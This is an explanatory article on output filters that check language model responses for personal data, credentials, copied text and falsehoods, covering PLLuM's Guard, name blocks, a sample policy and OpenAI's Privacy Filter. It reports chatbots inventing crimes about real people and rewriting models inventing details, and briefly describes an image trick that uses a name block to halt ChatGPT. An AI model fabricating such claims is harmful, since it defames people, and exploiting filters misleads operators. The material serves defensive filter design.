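# Output filters that remove sensitive or inaccurate content from language model responses

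## What an output filter does

An output filter is a component outside a language model that checks the model's response and can change or withhold it before the user sees it. It may block the whole response, cover up a phone number, delete a sentence, or send the text back for rewriting. Filters are needed because of how language models produce text. A model repeatedly picks a likely next token (a word or a piece of one) until the response is complete. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) note in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* that nothing in this procedure verifies whether the result is correct or harmful.

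An output filter checks a language model's response for sensitive or inaccurate content after the model writes it. This doesn't change the model, so if the filter blocks a response and someone asks the same question again, the model will probably write much the same thing, and the filter will have to catch it again.

### The model and the system around it

Output filtering only makes sense if "model" and "system" are kept apart. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed how academic papers, laws and standards use the two words and found the distinction unclear almost everywhere. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and in early 2023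 its model was GPT-3.5. Similarly, under a recital of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model is an essential component of a system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one.

An output filter belongs to the system around the model, which limits what it can do. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training set, a case Sun and colleagues discuss. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not change the model, which may still have contained the data. Similarly, a filter can keep a person's address out of every response while the model's weights still hold the address, which is why its effect is called suppression. Anyone who downloads an open model without the surrounding system does not get the filter.

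After the model writes a response, a detector scores it. The score may be a plain yes or no (for example, whether a string has the format of a bank account number) or a number between 0 and 1 from a trained classifier. A rule then compares the score with a threshold, the score at which the filter acts, to determine whether the user receives the response, an altered version of it, or a refusal. Operators choose the detector and the rule separately, so two filters with the same detector can behave very differently if one acts at 0.5 and the other at 0.9.

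Three other measures are easy to confuse with output filtering. An input check screens the user's request before the model processes it. Refusal training adjusts the model so that it declines certain requests, though the knowledge behind the answer may well remain in the model. Retraining on different data changes the knowledge held in the model's weights, and is the other main way to alter what a model writes. Operators tend to combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors, and warns that such safeguards do not reliably prevent harm in all contexts. An input check can't replace an output filter, because the answer to a harmless question such as "When does the passport office close?" can still be wrong or contain a clerk's home number.

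### Sensitive content and inaccurate content

"Sensitive" here covers four kinds of content:

- personal data, such as a name together with an address or a national identity number;
- credentials, such as passwords and access keys;
- prohibited instructions, meaning directions for something the operator's policy rules out, like building a weapon;
- copied text, meaning long passages that the model reproduces from somebody else's work.

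"Inaccurate" covers false statements, outdated statements, and statements that the source given to the model does not support.

A detector can often spot sensitive content from the response alone, since an identity number, for example, has a recognisable format. Inaccuracy is harder to detect because "The office closes at four" looks the same whether or not it is true. The detector has to compare the statement with a source, which may itself be wrong. The Polish government has a chatbot in mObywatel, its app for digital documents and public services. According to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), the team found that official instructions were sometimes outdated, and restricted the assistant to sources that the Ministry of Digital Affairs controls. A filter that checks whether sources support an answer will pass a false answer that repeats an outdated web page, and will flag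 a correct fact that the model added from outside the documents it was given.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical test, reviewers read 100 responses and agree that 20 contain something the filter should remove. The filter then runs on the same 100 responses.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains content to remove | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 4 | 76 | 80 |
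| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Suppose a filter checks 100 responses, 20 of which contain content it should remove, and flags 16, 12 of them correctly. Prevalence, the share of responses that contain such content before filtering, is 20% (20 of 100). Recall, the share of responses with such content that the filter flags, is 60% (12 of 20). Precision, the share of flagged responses that are flagged correctly, is 75% (12 of 16). The false positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that the filter wrongly flags, is 5% (4 of 80).

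Readers often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Both depend on the four wrong flags, but precision is calculated over all flags and the false positive rate over all acceptable responses. In the table, the filter wrongly flags only 5% of acceptable responses, yet a quarter of all its flags are wrong.

Lowering the threshold makes the filter flag more responses. Some of the 8 misses and some of the 76 acceptable responses can move into the left-hand column, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay the same. The operator needs a better detector to raise recall and lower the false positive rate at the same time, because changing the threshold can't do both.

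A single measure of a filter's accuracy can be misleading without the others. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski et al., 2026) compares two small Polish safety classifiers on real users' prompts. These were inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for outputs. HerBERT-PL-Guard had a false positive rate of 4.70%, which sounds tolerable, but its precision was 31.55%, so about two in three of its flags were wrong. The smaller version of Bielik Guard had a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 77.65%. If both classifiers ran on the same prompts, these figures imply that each made about 2.2 correct flags for every 100 acceptable prompts. They therefore caught roughly the same amount of bad material, and nearly all of the difference in precision came from false alarms.

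### One response through the PLLuM filter

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models from a consortium of six research institutions, with funding from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' filter, Guard, which is a proxy, a server between the user and the model that every request and response passes through. The team built Guard on Guardrails AI, an open-source framework with a library of ready-made checks, but trained its own classifiers. Language was probably one reason. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model (a separate model trained to judge whether a text breaks a written content policy), supports eight languages, and Polish is not among those listed in *PL-Guard* (2025).

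Suppose a resident asks why the city turned down a building permit, and the model drafts four sentences. One gives the appeal deadline, one explains which form to use, one names the case officer and gives a private mobile number, and the last calls the officer an idiot. Guard's synchronous mode waits until the draft is complete.

Guard first anonymises the text, using a detector based on Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data. The detector looks for names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identity numbers. Guard replaces each detected span (a continuous stretch of text) with a placeholder such as PERSON. This masking removes the officer's name and number but leaves the rest of the sentence. A name the detector misses goes through unmasked, and Kocoń and colleagues report no separate error rates for the module, so their claim that running it first guarantees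 compliance with European privacy law for everything downstream is too strong.

Masking can also remove too much. Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026) covers a related PLLuM tool that anonymises documents for civil servants. In tests, the tool removed not only the dates that needed protection but also the documents' issue dates, which should stay visible. NASK, the state research institute behind the tool, told the newspaper that its September release had made the masking considerably more accurate.

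Next, a keyword engine checks the content for slurs, patterns typical of personal data, and phrases people use to get around a model's restrictions. It is fast and entirely literal. Three classifiers, one each for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression, then cover what a word list can't. All three use HerBERT, a Polish text-analysis model, with small add-on layers called adapters, which saves memory on the graphics processors. The sentence about the idiot should score high for aggression.

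When a check fails, Guard sends the model a repair prompt, which is an instruction to revise or redact the offending passage. Guard then runs the checks again on the new version before delivering it. The operator can choose to return a fixed message instead. If the revision works, the resident receives the deadline, the form, and a sentence about an officer whose name and number are masked.

Many chat products show text while the model is still writing. In this streaming mode, Guard checks each sentence before forwarding it. If the fourth sentence fails, the first three are already on the resident's screen. Guard can't rewrite them, so it cuts the stream and sends a refusal.

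If the deadline in the first sentence had been wrong, it would still have gone through in either mode. Kocoń and colleagues present Guard as enforcing factuality as well as safety, but none of the modules they describe compares a statement with a source. To make errors less likely before the filter runs, they use a prompt that restricts the model to the retrieved documents and requires it to cite them, or to return a set sentence if they hold no answer.

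### How well the PLLuM filter did

The classifiers' performance varied a good deal. On test texts not used in training, the harmful-content classifier reached a precision of 91% and a recall of 94%, and the erotic-content classifier reached 88% and 86%. The verbal-aggression classifier reached 64% and 68%, so it missed about one aggressive text in three and might have missed our rude sentence too. Its reported F1, a kind of average that must lie between precision and recall, is 0.76, but 0.64 and 0.68 would give 0.66. At least one of the three reported numbers is therefore wrong.

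To test the filter as a whole, an independent ethics board wrote 1,600 items, 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed, which the team never used for training. Kocoń and colleagues report the results in two rows, for "neutral" and "adversarial" prompts. The numbers fit best if both rows describe the same test, with one row calculated for the allowed items and the other for the disallowed items. On that reading, Guard stopped about 920 of the 1,000 disallowed items and wrongly stopped about 30 of the 600 allowed ones, which gives a recall of 92%, a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 97%. This agrees with their summary that Guard cuts violations by an order of magnitude. But the test covered the entire stack, including the checks on the user's input, so the output filter's contribution to the 92% is unknown.

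### An assistant with one million responses a month

A hypothetical government assistant answers citizens' questions about permits, benefits and identity documents, and gives one million responses a month. That volume is realistic. The OECD reports 600,000 uses of the mObywatel assistant in its first two months, and *KPRM i Senat wkraczają w świat algorytmów* (Tokarz, 2026) reports that it had handled more than 1.17 million messages in 730,000 conversations by late August 2026. The hypothetical assistant is perhaps two or three times as busy.

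If 1% of a model's one million monthly responses contain something to remove, a filter with the recall (92%) and false positive rate (5%) from the PLLuM test would catch 9,200 of those 10,000 responses and miss 800. It would also flag 5% of the 990,000 acceptable responses, or 49,500. Only 16% of the month's 58,700 flags would be correct.

The PLLuM test gave a precision of 97% with the same recall and false positive rate because disallowed items made up 62.5% of the test, compared with 1% here. For right flags to outnumber wrong ones at this prevalence, the assistant's filter would need a false positive rate below about 0.93%. Bielik Guard's rate of 0.63% on user prompts suggests that a small classifier can achieve this, though doing so while keeping a recall of 92% is harder.

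## Deciding what to remove and what to do when it is found

People often disagree about what a filter should remove. Two reviewers who read "Ask for Anna Nowak at the district office" may disagree about whether to remove the name. The estimate that 1% of the assistant's responses contain something to remove depends on agreement about such cases. Until an operator writes a policy that settles them, nobody can count the filter's misses or false alarms.

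A convenient way to record these decisions is a table with four columns: the category of content, its definition, the borderline cases with a ruling on each, and the action the filter takes. The definition needs the most care. "Phone numbers" is a poor definition because it includes the passport office's switchboard. Magnussen and Böhme point out in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that tools that find phone numbers in text can't distinguish a person's number from a business's, and only the person's number is personal data. Similarly, the name of a disease reveals nothing about anyone unless it appears with a person's name. "A phone number that reaches a private individual" is a better definition, but the operator has to work out how a detector could identify such numbers, perhaps by comparing each number with a directory of public offices.

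The column of borderline cases lets reviewers label test examples consistently, and developers can also use its text as instructions for a guard model. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* offers some evidence that written definitions help. It describes a gateway that uses a written codebook to screen text on its way into a model. The gateway neutralised 90% of the risk from trade secrets, while the baseline methods neutralised less than 5%. Trade secrets have no fixed format, so pattern matching was likely to do badly on them. The gateway also reasoned at length about each text, so its result can't be credited to the codebook alone.

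### The actions and what they cost

Blocking replaces the whole response with a fixed refusal. This suits a response that is harmful throughout, such as directions for building a weapon. When only part of a response is a problem, blocking removes the useful parts too. For example, a resident who asks about an appeal isn't told the deadline because the same response contained a clerk's mobile number. The resident also doesn't learn what went wrong, and may rephrase the question until a response passes the filter.

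A trained detector can mask text without a second call to the language model, but masking typically fails when the remaining words still identify the person. If a filter masks the name in a sentence about "the only paediatrician in the village", the neighbours will still know who it is. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes this criticism of masking by word patterns, which it says misses context, can't withstand a motivated adversary and gives people a false sense of safety. The paper is about users' prompts, but someone trying to identify a person from a masked response has the same clues.

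Deleting a claim is more precise, but the filter first has to split the response into claims and score each one. The remaining text may also depend on the deleted claim. Suppose a draft reads "You can appeal within 14 days. For building permits the limit is 7 days." If the filter wrongly deletes the second sentence, the first will mislead anyone appealing a building permit decision.

A language model can rewrite the passage to remove the problem while keeping the text natural. This requires another model call, and the editing model can make things up. Magnussen and Böhme cite *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models asked to obscure private details may replace them with plausible but invented ones. For example, a rewrite meant to hide that a man lives in Gdańsk might say he lives in Łódź. The filter would then have protected his private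 information by adding a false statement about him. A visible placeholder avoids this by showing the reader that something is missing. An operator who allows rewriting should therefore check accuracy after the rewrite as well as before it.

Regenerating means asking the model for a new response, which roughly doubles the work of writing and checking. PLLuM's repair prompt is one version. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) tests another, Self-Sanitize, on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The system interrupts the model partway through a response and gives it the unfinished text, with a notice that the text may infringe someone's privacy. If the request was malicious, the prompt tells the model to apologise and explain why it can't help, and allows "uh" and "hmm" to show a change of mind. One weakness is that the model that wrote the flagged text also judges whether the interruption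 was justified. A regenerated response can also contain new errors.

A warning adds a note to the response without removing anything, so the user loses no content, but it offers very little protection. In a statement reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a lawyer at noyb, a data protection organisation in Vienna, said that a "tiny disclaimer" about possible mistakes "clearly isn't enough". Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, also find disclaimers inadequate, and add that people will believe models more readily as the models improve. Warnings are reasonable where an error would be only a nuisance, as with the opening hours of a small office.

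Human reviewers can apply judgement that no detector has, but they are slow and expensive. At two minutes each, the hypothetical assistant's 58,700 flags a month would take about 1,960 hours to review. That is full-time work for 13 people, who would spend most of their time on acceptable responses while residents waited for answers. Human review makes more sense for complaints and new borderline cases, which are fewer and can wait a day.

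### Name blocks

A name block is a filter rule that stops any response containing a particular person's name. Operators have used it when a model kept producing falsehoods about someone.

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on court cases around Tübingen in Germany. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser, a fraudster who preyed on widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution, and gave out his phone number and home address. The crimes came from cases he had covered. According to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), Microsoft promised a Bavarian data protection official that it would delete the false content. Bernklau said the deletion lasted three days and that Copilot then seemed to block his name completely. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reports that Bernklau's attempt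 at legal action initially failed.

The block did not protect anyone else. When Bernklau entered the name of a Tübingen judge he knew, Copilot presented the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. The same error can affect anyone named in court reports, which is a reason to prefer general rules to lists of names, as the French data protection regulator does.

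OpenAI also had a list of names. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that conversations broke off at the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, so the block was in the ChatGPT system rather than the model. It also applied to responses. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, is quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024) as observing that ChatGPT failed on any question "for which my name is the answer".

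The list is hard to explain by a single criterion. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to get ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Mark Walters did sue OpenAI for defamation, but ChatGPT could still write his name. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted the block.

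Filtering on a person's name can block accurate information along with the error. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure in the case. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused and said that it could not filter on his name without blocking all information about him.

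That is true of a filter that matches only names. A narrower rule could delete any claim about Schrems's birth date and keep the rest of the response. It would need a detector that can connect "he was born in" with a name three sentences earlier, and it would miss some cases. Still, OpenAI's answer seems to describe its 2024 filter more than a limit on filters in general.

noyb took the case to the Austrian regulator in April 2024, arguing that OpenAI had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that requires personal data to be accurate. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records an attempt at conciliation, a finding in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone to decide, and a transfer to a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025. About two and a half years after the filing, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its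 cases, still showed the complaint as pending.

### Why a name block fails, and when to use one anyway

A name block matches a string, and many people can share the same name. Ars Technica guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of David Mayers, and gives the example of a teacher who can't get a class list sorted because one pupil has that name. The block also misses an accusation against "the Tübingen court reporter", because it doesn't contain the reporter's name. Binns and Edwards therefore expect such filters to block both too much and too little.

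A block also removes true information. Magnussen and Böhme worry that readers and possible employers who rely on chatbots will no longer find Bernklau's work. A block can remove far more acceptable responses than false ones. Suppose a blocked name appears in 400 of the hypothetical assistant's responses each month, and 10 of them repeat a false accusation. The block catches all 10, so its recall is 100%, but it also removes the other 390, which were acceptable, so its precision is 2.5%.

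Filtering an error out of a model's responses does not correct it in the model. In 2023 the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model. Binns and Edwards report that OpenAI put a filter on his name instead. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that the company delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It does not seem to have done so.

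Name blocks can help an attacker. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name "David Mayer" into an image in barely legible type, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica suggests that a website owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

The argument for a name block is that it works at once and needs no retraining. Binns and Edwards call retraining a model without the unwanted data effective but fairly costly, and no operator is likely to do it to correct one person's birthday. For a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a child abuser, no answer is clearly better than that one. Magnussen and Böhme themselves accept that a cautious operator might prefer giving no information about a person to giving false information. In Bernklau's case, Microsoft's first remedy failed within three days.

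This is a good argument for a block in the first days after a serious accusation, while the operator writes and tests a narrower filter, but a poor one for leaving the block in place. Ars Technica first ran into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, and it was still there in December 2024.

Filtering a person's data out of the next training run also relies on matching strings, so it can miss some of that data. In a case that Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed in May 2025, OpenAI told a complainant that it has no index of the individuals in its training data. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) notes that OpenAI found no trace of the complainant's address and agreed to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs.

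### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) calls the story completely false but notes that ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right, and came close to the age gap between them.

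A filter that detected the invented crime should have blocked this response entirely, because nearly every sentence depended on that crime. If the filter had deleted only the sentence about the conviction, the reader would still have read about two dead boys, a shocked nation and a 21-year prison term.

noyb asked for more than suppression. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, until it produces accurate results about Holmen. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make a repeat less likely. The Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports noyb's concern that the false information may still be in the training data, although a story that the model made up need never have been there. The original conversation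 also remained available, and no output filter can recall a response that the user already has.

noyb filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025, and by the end of June the Irish regulator had taken the lead. noyb still listed the case as pending a year and eight months after filing.

### Eight kinds of inaccuracy about people

ChatGPT invented Holmen's crimes, while Copilot misstated Bernklau's role in real ones. A detector that catches one of these errors may well miss the other. Magnussen and Böhme divide inaccuracies about people into eight kinds, which can overlap.

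| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents something about a person | Holmen as a convicted murderer |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | Bernklau as the offender in cases he reported on |
| Relation | The model changes a real connection | Mark Walters as treasurer of a foundation that had given him an award |
| Identity | The model confuses or merges people with similar names | Two US senators called Grundy, a century apart, as one man |
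| Time | A date is wrong or the information is outdated | Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister in December 2024, although she resigned in 2023 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama as born in Kenya |
| Context | The model moves real words or events into another setting | A line from a Bob Marley song as something he said in an interview |
| Inference | The model draws a conclusion without evidence | A woman as a mother, because she is a woman |

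Magnussen and Böhme consider wrong facts, wrong locations and outdated information relatively straightforward, because they mainly need to be removed. The other kinds are harder. A search for Bernklau's name together with "child abuse" would find genuine articles, so a detector that only checks whether both appear in the same source would fail to flag the accusation. The policy's definition should explicitly cover a person's role, so that reviewers and detectors check whether the source shows the person committing the act or only reporting, judging or witnessing it.

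The list is based on few documented cases. Magnussen and Böhme began with five kinds, expanded the list to eight after discussions with experts, and say there may be more. They don't estimate how common each kind is, so an operator has to find that out from the assistant's responses.

### A policy for the hypothetical assistant

Addresses are the hardest entry for a government assistant, because a tax office and a private flat can have addresses in the same format. The operator can settle most cases with a directory of public offices. The filter lets through any address in the directory, even next to an official's name, and masks any other address that the response links to a person. Officials' homes are not in the directory, so the filter treats their addresses like those of any other private home.

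Two exceptions should be decided in advance. If a village mayor receives the public at home, a member of staff checks this once and adds the address to the directory. A resident who types in their own address for help with a form should get it back unmasked, since masking it would protect nobody.

Name blocks get a row of their own with a time limit, so that an emergency measure can't become permanent through neglect. If a response falls under several rows, the filter applies the most restrictive action. The completed policy might look like this:

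| Category | Definition | Borderline case and ruling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public official's office address | An address in the directory of public offices | The mayor's office is also the mayor's home: staff decide once and update the directory | Pass |
| Private person's home address | An address outside the directory that the response links to an identifiable person | The user typed in their own address: pass | Mask |
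| Identity numbers and credentials | A real national identity number, password or access key | A sample number in the instructions for a form: pass if it is on the list of samples | Mask |
| Accusation against a person | A claim of crime or misconduct that no approved source supports, including a wrong role in a real case | The source names the person as judge, reporter or witness: treat the accusation as false | Delete the claim; block the response if the rest depends on it |
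| Wrong official information | A deadline, fee or requirement that conflicts with the current official source | Two official pages disagree: send the conflict to staff and link to both pages | Regenerate once, then delete the claim and link to the source |
| Details that change at short notice | Opening hours or waiting times from a source more than a week old | The office has announced a closure: treat as wrong official information | Warn |
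| Prohibited instructions | Practical directions for forging documents, fraud or violence | How to report a forged document: pass | Block |
| Copied text | A long passage from a work under copyright | A statute or an official form: pass | Regenerate as a short summary |
| Verified complaint about a falsehood | A false claim about a named person that staff have confirmed | Other people share the name: match a second detail, such as a profession or town | Delete the claim; if that fails, block the name for up to 14 days while staff write a narrower rule |

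## Finding and masking personal data, credentials and copied text

The filter can apply the hypothetical assistant's policy only to items it finds. It can find a card number by its fixed format, and a copied article by comparing it with the original, if the operator has it. A stranger's name has no fixed format and no original to compare it with, so the filter has to work out from the surrounding words that it is a name.

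### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression describes the shape of a string in a compact notation. For a US social security number, the shape is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. A program scans the response and marks every match. Good patterns also use nearby words. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern that matches a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it does not match someone's years of employment.

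Some numbers also contain a check digit, which lets a program test whether the number is valid. Card numbers use the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

One example is 4111 1111 1111 1111, a card number that developers use for testing. The program doubles the 4 to get 8, and doubles seven of the 1s to get 14 in total. The other eight 1s add 8, so the total is 30, a multiple of 10, and the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

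Only one in ten random 16-digit strings passes the card-number checksum, so checking it removes about 90% of the false alarms that order numbers and file references would otherwise cause. Test card numbers also pass, so the policy needs a list of them. The checksum rejects a real card number with one wrong digit, an error language models can easily make, even though the response still exposes the other 15 digits. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore flag anything that the text presents as a card number, valid or not, and leave the checksum to a later step. A reasonable compromise is to require a valid checksum for a bare number but not for one that follows the words "card number".

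Yashwant and colleagues tested patterns on 100 synthetic résumés with nine personal items each. They added a rule that masked the applicant's name, which the system knew in advance. Together, the patterns and the rule caught 800 of the 900 items (88.9%) in a median of 0.2 milliseconds per résumé. The 100 missed items were all names of people the applicants gave as references.

Adding a trained name detector raised the figure to 100%. This is weak evidence because the résumés had the same layout and drew on only five reference names. The 88.9% doesn't generalize either, since it only reflects that one item in nine was a stranger's name. The detector also marked the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person until the team added a list of words to ignore.

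### Matching against stored text

An operator that holds a copy of a text can check whether a response repeats it. For example, GitHub Copilot (a programming tool, not the chatbot that accused Martin Bernklau) has a setting that withholds suggestions matching public code.

Comparing each response with every stored file would take too long, so a filter can use an index of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n set to 4, "You can appeal within 14 days" contains three: "You can appeal within", "can appeal within 14" and "appeal within 14 days". The operator uses a hash function to turn every n-gram in the stored text into a short number of fixed length, and saves the numbers in a table. The same words always give the same number, so the filter can hash the n-grams in the response and look for matches in the table. A lookup takes about the same time whether the table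 covers a thousand files or a billion, and a long series of matches indicates a copied passage.

This method misses near copies because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. A 50-word passage contains 41 ten-word n-grams. If someone replaces every tenth word, none of them match the original, even though 90% of the words are the same. A smaller n would catch this copy, but it would also match more ordinary phrases.

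In code, renaming a variable throughout a file has the same effect. The filter can replace every variable name with one placeholder before hashing, or compare the code's structure instead of its wording. Either method finds more copies but also more coincidental matches. *SWHForest* (2026) describes a structural index of public code and a manual check of 60 matches that were not identical. In 82% of them, the code made the same call with renamed variables, which an exact lookup would have missed. But all 60 were boilerplate, routine code that programmers write repeatedly and that there is little reason to withhold.

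The index also matched the reference solutions for 227 of 496 tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, but only 15 of 164 in HumanEval, another programming test. Some of the MBPP solutions may well be online. Very short programs also tend to look alike, so a filter for copied code should require a minimum length.

*CodeGenLink* (2025) presents an alternative to withholding the code. Its tool searches the web for code similar to what the model wrote, then shows the developer the likely source and its licence. When the licence allows reuse with attribution, this is more useful than blocking the code.

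Exact matching also misses personal data when a response changes its format. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares an exact-string check of model responses with a language model judge that reads the whole response. Claude-4.5 scored 53.94% for safety under the string check but 44.36% under the judge, because its responses reprinted personal data in a different format. Removing spaces and hyphens before the comparison would catch some of these cases.

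The hypothetical operator could also store hashes of its own access keys, which would let it detect a leaked key without keeping a readable list. It shouldn't do this with national identity numbers, because they are so short that someone who stole the hashes could hash every possible number and see which ones match.

### How the Privacy Filter labels text

Finding a stranger's name requires a span detector, a model trained to use context to identify sensitive stretches of text. OpenAI (2026) released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026, and anyone can download it. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop.

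*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the filter from a model that generates text. The developers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that predicts a privacy label. A model generating text can use only the text to the left of a token, because the rest doesn't exist yet. The developers removed this restriction, so each layer of the filter can use 128 tokens on either side. They then trained the model on labelled public and synthetic text.

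The Privacy Filter has eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords and access keys. The first six are meant to cover only information about private people. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning (B), inside (I) or end (E) of a span, or as a single-token span (S). With one more label, O, for tokens outside any span, there are 33 in total.

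The model gives each token 33 scores, one per label. A procedure called a Viterbi decoder then finds the valid sequence of labels with the highest total score. Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as one that marks the end of a name but not its start.

### Decoding one sentence by hand

Suppose the assistant writes "Contact Rose Hill". Rose Hill might be a clerk or a district with its own office. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each word as one token and uses only the labels for names. The scores are invented.

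| Token | O | B | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rose | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hill | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The highest scores taken separately give O, O, E, which is invalid because the E has no B before it. Only 13 of the 125 possible sequences are valid. The decoder works from left to right and keeps the best valid route to each label:

1. "Contact" can be O with a score of 5, or B or S with a score of 0. It can't be I or E, because no span has begun.
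2. For "Rose", the best route to O scores 5 + 3 = 8, the best route to B scores 5 + 2 = 7, and the best route to S scores 5 + 1 = 6. I and E would need a B on "Contact", so they score 0.
3. "Hill" is the last token, so it must be O, S or E. The best route to O scores 8 + 2 = 10 and the best route to S scores 8 + 1 = 9. E has to follow a B or an I, and its best route scores 7 + 4 = 11.

The highest total is 11. Tracing that route back gives O, B, E, so the filter masks "Rose Hill" as a person.

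The operator can change this result with a transition bias, a number that the decoder adds to a sequence's total whenever one given kind of label follows another. Suppose the operator adds 1 each time O follows O. The sequence O, O, O contains two O-to-O steps, so its total rises from 10 to 12. O, B, E contains none and stays at 11, so the filter now leaves "Rose Hill" visible. This avoids a false alarm and helps precision if Rose Hill is a district, but it misses a name and lowers recall if Rose Hill is a clerk.

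With all 33 labels, even three tokens have 35,937 possible label sequences. The decoder makes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons for each new token, so it doesn't need to list every sequence.

The Privacy Filter has six transition biases, which the operator can adjust without retraining. They cover staying outside a span, starting one, continuing it, closing it and moving straight to another. The biases appear to apply to all categories, so a setting that stops the filter from masking harmless dates may also make it miss passwords.

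### OpenAI's results

De Bourcy and colleagues tested the Privacy Filter on three datasets. The table gives their results without the later correction for missing labels, but a rule-based clean-up had already removed some wrong labels from PII-Masking-300k. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k: synthetic text in six languages | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
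| CredData: credentials in code | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 |
| SPY: legal and medical questions, before fine-tuning | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| SPY, after training on 1% of its training data | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| SPY, after training on 10% of its training data | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

These figures count tokens. On CredData, F1 drops to 0.617 if the filter has to mark the exact span. This matters for masking because a filter that finds most of a password can leave its last few characters on the screen. About a quarter of the tokens marked as secrets on CredData were not secrets. Precision could be much lower for a public information assistant because it should almost never write a password.

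The model's precision on SPY is low partly because the dataset uses a different policy. SPY counts only the details of the person asking the question, so masking a doctor's name is an error. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data was enough to teach the model the SPY rules, which suggests that an operator with its own written policy could teach it to the model by labelling examples.

Another test measured how much the filter relies on clues such as "my home landline number". Overall recall was 0.863 when the clue came just before the item, 0.705 when it came just after, and 0.584 when there was none. For phone numbers, recall fell from 0.919 with a clue in front to 0.318 without one, while recall for email addresses was still 0.962 without a clue. Physical addresses are the hardest entry in the hypothetical assistant's policy to detect, with recall of only 0.414 even with a clue in front.

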